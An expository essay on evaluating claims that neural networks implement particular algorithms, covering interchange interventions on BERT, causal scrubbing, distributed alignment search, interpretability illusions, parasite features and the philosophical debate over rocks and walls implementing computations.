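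The same idea applies to the 2020 study. Suppose the location might hold lexrel, the hypothesis word, the final answer or nothing that affects the output. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if each intervention has two possible results, distinguishing C groups of candidates takes at least log₂ C interventions in the worst case. Four candidates therefore require at least two, and two are enough here. Both swaps use the source "not holding trees, not holding plants", for which the correct answer is neutral.

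| What the location holds | Base: holding plants, holding flowers | Base: not holding plants, not holding flowers |
|---|---|---|
| lexrel | entailment | neutral |
| The hypothesis word | entailment | entailment |
| The final answer | neutral | neutral |
| Nothing that affects the output | neutral | entailment |

Each row has a different pair of results. In practice, researchers would repeat both swaps with many sentences and words, because BERT makes mistakes and the location might hold something that isn't on the list.

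### Rivals that causal scrubbing cannot separate

Some rival algorithms can pass every swap that a test allows. Causal scrubbing, a related method from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replaces values inside a network with values computed from other inputs, chosen so that the replacement should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. For example, if a unit only records whether a number is greater than 3, its value for 5 should work just as well when the number is 8. The method then measures how much worse the network performs.

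*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports that, in tests on small artificial systems with known workings, causal scrubbing could not distinguish hypotheses with the same input-output behavior. If the hypothesis is that one part of a network sorts a list, it passes whether that part uses QuickSort or MergeSort. In a simple test with two numbers, a hypothesis with the wrong internal steps but the right answers had an error of 0, the same as the correct hypothesis, while random labels had an error of 0.49.

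This limit applies to what happens inside a part that the hypothesis treats as a single step. The researchers also tested 24 orders in which a system might add four digits. All give the same total, but hypotheses that assigned the wrong partial sums to the system's parts scored worse. To distinguish two sorting procedures, a hypothesis would similarly have to specify their intermediate steps and where those steps take place. Interchange interventions have the same limit, since a successful test for lexrel doesn't show how BERT computed it.

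Causal scrubbing can also accept a hypothesis that gets the input-output behavior wrong. In one example, the task is "exclusive or", but the system returns the first of the two inputs, so it is wrong half the time. The false hypothesis says that the system returns the second input. Under this hypothesis, the method may replace the first input freely, which corrects some wrong answers and makes as many right answers wrong. The average error stays at about 0.5, so causal scrubbing accepts the hypothesis. IIA avoids this problem because it compares the outputs for each swap before averaging.

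### When two algorithms can both be right

Several algorithms can be true of one network if they describe it at different levels of detail. Alpaca's lower-bound check is the two-check algorithm with one variable left out, so both can score well without conflict. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues note that treating a computational model as a causal model requires a way to divide it into variables and a suitable notion of intervention. Different ways of dividing the same network can give different algorithms.

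Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations with different purposes or levels of detail can coexist. They call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Treating a difference in place as incompatibility seems too strict, because a value can pass through several layers on its way to the output, and swapping it at any of them may work.

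A more practical test is to compare the algorithms' predictions for the same physical change to the network. If the predictions differ, at most one of them is correct.

| Two descriptions | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|
| Alpaca checks the lower amount; Alpaca checks both amounts | No, the first leaves out a variable |
| A unit is on for "A or B"; the same unit is off for "neither" | No, they use different names for the same states |
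| Layer 3 holds the word; layer 6 holds lexrel | No, they can be successive steps |
| A vector at layer 3 holds only the word; the same vector holds lexrel | Yes, they predict different outputs for some swaps |
| A location holds x + y; the same location holds y + z | Yes, they predict different sums for some swaps |

Arguably, even a real conflict hardly matters if both algorithms predict the network's behavior and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues consider this view reasonable when researchers state what they want the explanation for. But two algorithms that agree on all the swaps tested so far may disagree on others, as the networks that read colors instead of shapes did once the researchers edited the images.

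In the 2020 study, the rival algorithm casts more doubt on the claim about layer 3 than on the broader claim that BERT computes lexrel. BERT could hold the word at layer 3 and compute the relation a few layers later. It could also combine the two words and the "not" in a single step, without ever storing the relation separately. Running the two separating swaps at later layers would help tell these possibilities apart.

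## Does a better search for the location turn partial agreement into full agreement?

The BERT studies copied whole vectors, each belonging to one token at one layer. But nothing in training makes a network keep each variable in its own vector, so the agreement may have been partial because the studies tested only whole vectors. In 2023 some of the same researchers published a way to search within vectors, and the score on MoNLI rose to 100%. But a less restricted search also finds more agreement in networks that don't implement the algorithm, so a higher score isn't necessarily better evidence that a network does.

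### Variables that no single unit holds

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* illustrates the problem with a small network that computes logical AND. True is encoded as 1 and false as 0. The first hidden unit computes 0.94 times the first input minus 0.34 times the second, and the second computes 0.34 times the first input plus 0.94 times the second. The network outputs true if the two units add up to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true.

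Suppose the first unit holds the first input. If the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true), replacing the base's first input with the source's gives the algorithm two trues, so it outputs true. In the network, the first unit takes the value 0.60 from the source and the second keeps its base value of 0.94. These add up to 1.54, and the network outputs false.

But the two units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating them back gives one coordinate equal to the first input and another equal to the second. If we swap the first coordinate and undo the rotation, the units now add up to 1.88 and the network outputs true. Of the 32 possible swaps, 30 succeed with the original units and all 32 succeed with the rotated coordinates. The network is the same in both cases, and only our way of dividing it into parts has changed.

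### How distributed alignment search works

In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search finds one by training:

1. Choose a vector in the network and decide how many dimensions to give each variable.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix R, which starts out random.
3. Copy the chosen coordinates from the rotated source vector into the rotated base vector.
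4. Undo the rotation and let the later layers finish.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same swap, and adjust R slightly to bring them closer.
6. Repeat with many pairs of inputs.

For one variable, the new vector is

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\,h_{\text{base}} + P_1 R\,h_{\text{source}}\big).$$

P₁ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and P₀ does the reverse. Training changes only R and leaves the network's weights fixed. For BERT, trying every set of units would be infeasible, since there are more than 10²¹⁰ ways to choose 256 units out of 768. Training a rotation took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

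Choosing a set of units is a special case of rotation that only reorders the axes. The best rotation therefore scores at least as high as the best set of units, whether or not the algorithm is right. An increase in the score matters only if it is larger for the correct algorithm than for others.

### Results for hierarchical equality and MoNLI

The hierarchical equality task from the first section presents two pairs of shapes, and the answer is true if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The researchers trained small three-layer networks until they made no mistakes, even on objects that weren't in the training data. They then compared three algorithms that all solve the task. The best interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for each algorithm is shown below. Guessing would score about 0.5.

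| What the algorithm stores | Best block of units | Units closest to the learned rotation | Learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| The first object | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The score rose to almost 1 for the first two algorithms and stayed near chance for the third, as it should if the search is useful. The first two are compatible because the second is just the first with a variable left out.

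For MoNLI, the researchers fine-tuned a BERT model until it answered every example correctly, then searched the starting marker's vector at layers 7, 9 and 11.

| What the algorithm stores | Units closest to the learned rotation | Learned rotation |
|---|---|---|
| lexrel and whether there is a "not" | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| lexrel | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| One of the two changed words | 0.50 | 0.96 |

A better search did turn a poor match into a perfect one. But the rival algorithm also did well here, and I don't think the perfect score shows that BERT had computed lexrel by layer 9. INFER uses the two words only to compute the relation between them, so replacing both words always has the same effect as replacing lexrel. You could pass every test for lexrel by editing the two words before BERT reads the sentence, as long as BERT answers the edited sentences correctly. A location that holds both words and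 nothing about "not" would pass the tests for the same reason.

The researchers checked for this by training a second rotation inside the part they had found. On MoNLI, it recovered a word's identity with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, so they concluded that the part stores two words side by side. On the equality task, the same check for the first object scored only about 0.51. That part seems to hold the relation itself, or at least no rotation could separate the object from it.

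According to the paper, the learned scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training data. This matters little for the equality networks, which had 16 or 32 units per layer and 640,000 training swaps. But some of BERT's agreement on MoNLI could be memorization, because a rotation in 768 dimensions has about 295,000 adjustable numbers and the MoNLI rotations had only 10,000 to 24,000 training swaps.

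### Directions that ordinary inputs never use

A learned rotation can also find a location that the network doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen when the location is a single direction v. A swap along v gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{base}})\,v,$$

where p is how far each vector extends along v.

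Suppose, for example, that a vector has two numbers. The first is −1 for the base input and 1 for the source input, but the later layers don't use it. The second is 0 on every ordinary input, but a value of 1 would change the answer.

| What the swap copies | Base vector after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | (1, 0) | unchanged |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | unchanged |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | unchanged |
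| The part along the diagonal | (0, 1) | changed |

The variable does not reach the output through either number alone or through both together. A swap along the diagonal still produces the right change in output, because it copies part of the difference between the inputs from the first number into the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction "disconnected" and the second "dormant". A search optimized for the right change in output will combine them.

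They argue that the ingredients are common in a transformer's MLP layers, the blocks that process each token separately. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers. So at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations don't affect anything later, and the activations along some of these dimensions will probably differ between any two kinds of input.

Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode a name's position, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the task, according to earlier work. The same effect appeared in factual recall, where swapping activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the weights. This may explain why editing a fact can work even in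 layers that don't store it.

They still accept some learned locations. In the same name task, the search also found a direction for position in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, and further experiments supported this finding. They think directions in the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* objects that Makelov et al. define an illusion too broadly, because their definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. It attributes the cases they found in practice to how they trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is partly about whether a swap may use directions that later layers ignore. Suppose a network stores a variable along the diagonal, as (−1, −1) or (1, 1), and the next layer reads only the second number. The diagonal correctly describes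 how the network stores the variable, even though the first number has no effect.

I think the objection is right about the definition, but it doesn't remove the worry. We can tell the two toy networks apart by copying the whole vector, which changes the answer in the one that stores the variable along the diagonal but not in the one with the dormant direction. If swapping part of a vector changes the answer and swapping the whole vector doesn't, that difference needs an explanation. Arora and colleagues' "ever" and "never" task had this pattern, with a score of 0.10 for the whole vector and 5.50 for the learned direction.

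The pattern doesn't prove there is an illusion, though, because the vector could contain two real copies of the variable whose effects normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider that possible but implausible as a general explanation, since it would have to be true of nearly every MLP layer between two parts that pass the variable along. The two sides also didn't disagree that much in the end. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the 2024 published version of the original paper.

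### With a free enough map, any algorithm fits

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, a reversible transformation that we apply before the swap and undo afterward. The general idea of abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, for every swap between inputs. They make five assumptions:

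- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

None of these is about how the network reaches its answers. The paper proves that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding, so it is less demanding than it may sound.

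The addition example shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), the source is (4, 5, 6), and the network never computes x + y. Since every input produces a different vector, the map can identify the input from its vector and relabel that vector with two coordinates, one for S1 = x + y and one for everything else. Swapping the first coordinate gives "S1 = 9, the rest from (1, 2, 3)". No ordinary input has this label, so the map can assign it a vector that makes the later layers output 12. The swap then succeeds even though the map, rather than the network, computed x + y.

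Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting", and the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples. So they trained reversible neural networks to serve as the maps and tested them on new swaps.

On the equality task, rotations had worked in the early layers but failed in the third. With the more flexible maps, the algorithm that compares both pairs scored close to 100% in all three layers, so the apparent location of the comparisons in the network depended on the map. The same algorithm scored over 80% in a network with random weights.

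A second task had two rival algorithms, one based on "(a and b) or (b and c)" and the other on "b and (a or c)". With linear maps, the second fitted better, and the fit of the first fell to almost 0.5 in the later layers. With flexible maps, both fitted almost perfectly at nearly every setting, so the results gave much less reason to prefer one algorithm over the other.

They also tested Pythia language models of four sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters, on the same task of completing a sentence with the right name. The algorithm checks whether the first or the second name appears again and answers with the other one. Only the two larger models ever learned the task. But with a flexible map, the algorithm matched all four perfectly before any training.

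The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before the first step. The score for linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, which makes linear maps look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally.

Two results show the limits of these false matches. When the training and test names were different, the match with the untrained model disappeared, while the trained model still matched perfectly. On the equality task, no map trained on 1.28 million swaps gave the algorithm that stores the first object a score much above 50%. A flexible map could fit that algorithm only when the training data was cut to 1,000 swaps, and its score of over 99% was measured on those same swaps. So the theorem guarantees that a map exists, but in practice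 the search may not find it.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* shows that even a search limited to linear maps can find a rule that the model doesn't follow. It uses a rule that English doesn't have, in which the gender of the subject decides whether the verb is plural. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are". No competent language model follows the rule, so a good search should find nothing.

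The model does distinguish men from women, though, since it needs to choose between "he" and "she". It also has a direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear map can connect the two. In general, a swap of one coordinate under a linear map gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \langle r,\ h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\rangle\, w.$$

The swap reads the difference between source and base along direction r and writes it along direction w. The two directions must be the same under a rotation but can differ under other linear maps. This means r can be the direction for gender while w includes as much of the direction for number as the swap needs. The paper calls the result a parasite feature.

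Such a map provably exists whenever the model has one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. Swapping between a man and a woman then changes the verb, while swapping between two men doesn't. A similar result holds for rotations, with stricter conditions because a rotation can't amplify the difference.

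The experiments used a map that is only slightly freer than a rotation. It rotates the vector and then applies a linear transformation to two of the coordinates. The scores below are for the best layer, on the logarithmic scale that Arora and colleagues used. The numbers in parentheses are the factors by which a typical swap multiplied the odds of the verb that the invented rule predicts.

| Model | Rotation | Rotation plus linear step |
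|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 2.53 (13 times) | 2.46 (12 times) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 (8 times) | 2.83 (17 times) |

For comparison, the freer map scored 4.3 (a factor of about 74) for real subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, the main model in the study. The score for the made-up rule is lower but still far from zero. In GPT-2 medium, an ordinary rotation did as well as the freer map, so rotations may be finding parasites too.

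The gender rule is a warning rather than a real mistake, because nobody would seriously propose it. The study's other main example tests a hypothesis that researchers do take seriously, that the model has a variable for the carried 1 in the *MIB* benchmark's addition task. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. The freer map succeeded, so replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, changes the model's answer from 91 to 81.

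The researchers then trained the same kind of map to change the answer by some other amount, such as 7, so that the swap would turn 91 into 84. No sensible algorithm for addition subtracts 7 when there is nothing to carry, yet the swap worked at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 9. The earlier result therefore may not show that a better search found something a worse one missed.

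This shows that the map is too free, but not necessarily that the original match was false, since each amount had its own map. In a more direct test, the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the search had found for the carried 1. The model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. If the model relied on the dimensions from the search for carrying, it should have got many of the sums that need a carried 1 wrong. Models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the researchers call this strong evidence rather than proof. They also note that Llama may represent the carried 1 in a nonlinear form that their search couldn't find.

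Testing on new words doesn't reliably expose parasites, even though new names exposed the false match in the untrained Pythia model. In another experiment, the researchers trained a map to make the topic of a review control its sentiment. If the map worked, copying the topic from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into a sentence about a concert would make the model more likely to call the concert review negative. They trained the map on words such as "movie" and "dinner" and tested it on new ones such as "concert" and "breakfast". A typical swap still made the target label 37 times more likely relative to the other label. The map generalizes because the model distinguishes food from entertainment and has a direction for sentiment, although the connection the map makes between them is false.

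### Rocks, walls and rotated vectors

The dispute about whether almost any system implements almost any computation was an early version of this problem. Putnam argued in 1988 that a rock implements any simple program without inputs. The rock passes through a series of slightly different physical states, so if the program alternates between states A and B, we can label the rock's states A, B, A, B and so on. Searle similarly argued that a wall has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them would match the structure of the word processor WordStar.

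Chalmers replied that these labels only cover what the rock or the wall happened to do. Under his stricter condition, a system's parts must mirror the causal relations in the computation, even for situations that didn't arise.

Interchange interventions create situations that didn't arise and check what happens, which seems to meet this demand, but the 2025 theorem shows why it isn't enough. A flexible map passes all these tests, but it also determines what counts as a part, so choosing the map gives the same kind of freedom that Putnam had in labeling states. Chalmers anticipated something like this in 1996, when he showed that a system with the right inputs and outputs implements any simple automaton with that behavior, provided that the system keeps a complete record of its inputs and has a spare component with enough settings. Sutter and colleagues make very similar assumptions, requiring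 every input to produce a different activation and every layer to have a spare unit.

Geiger and colleagues (2025) treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. It should identify what makes a difference to the system's behavior, show what would happen if things were different, and make some control possible, at least in principle. An explanation that cites a parasite feature does give control, because the swap reliably changes the verb, but it misidentifies what makes the difference in ordinary use. For example, the gender of the subject doesn't explain why the model writes "are" after "The keys next to the counter".

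So before we can claim that a network implements an algorithm, we have to restrict which maps are allowed, just as Chalmers had to restrict what counts as a part. The restriction has to come from some view about how networks store information, and Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have to choose it case by case. Swaps alone can't justify the choice, because we need a map before we can define a swap.

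### What a claim should say about the map

A percentage means little if we don't know what kinds of map the researchers allowed. A claim of implementation should state at least:

- **The kind of map.** It could use fixed units, a rotation, a general linear map or something more flexible, and researchers should choose it before they see the scores and give a reason for the choice.
- **The search space.** This includes the layers and tokens they tried, the number of dimensions per variable, and whether the vectors come from the residual stream or from inside an MLP layer.
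- **The training and test inputs.** New combinations of familiar names are a much easier test than new names.
- **What the same search finds when it should find nothing.** Useful comparisons are an untrained network and an algorithm that the network clearly doesn't follow, such as subtracting 7 instead of 10.
- **Whether the network uses the location without the swap.** Researchers can delete the location, copy the whole vector, and check whether the part they found splits into simpler pieces.

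By this standard, the 2023 result for MoNLI is that a rotation trained on at most 24,000 swaps found 256 dimensions in BERT's layer 9 representation of its starting marker that passed every training swap for lexrel. Those dimensions also split almost perfectly into representations of two words. The paper tested untrained networks only on the equality task, where the search found nothing in small networks but scored above chance once the hidden layer was many times larger than the input.

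The 2020 and 2021 studies copied whole vectors at fixed locations and trained no map, so neither a dormant direction nor a parasite feature could have produced their successes. The studies did leave room to choose the location and the subset of examples.
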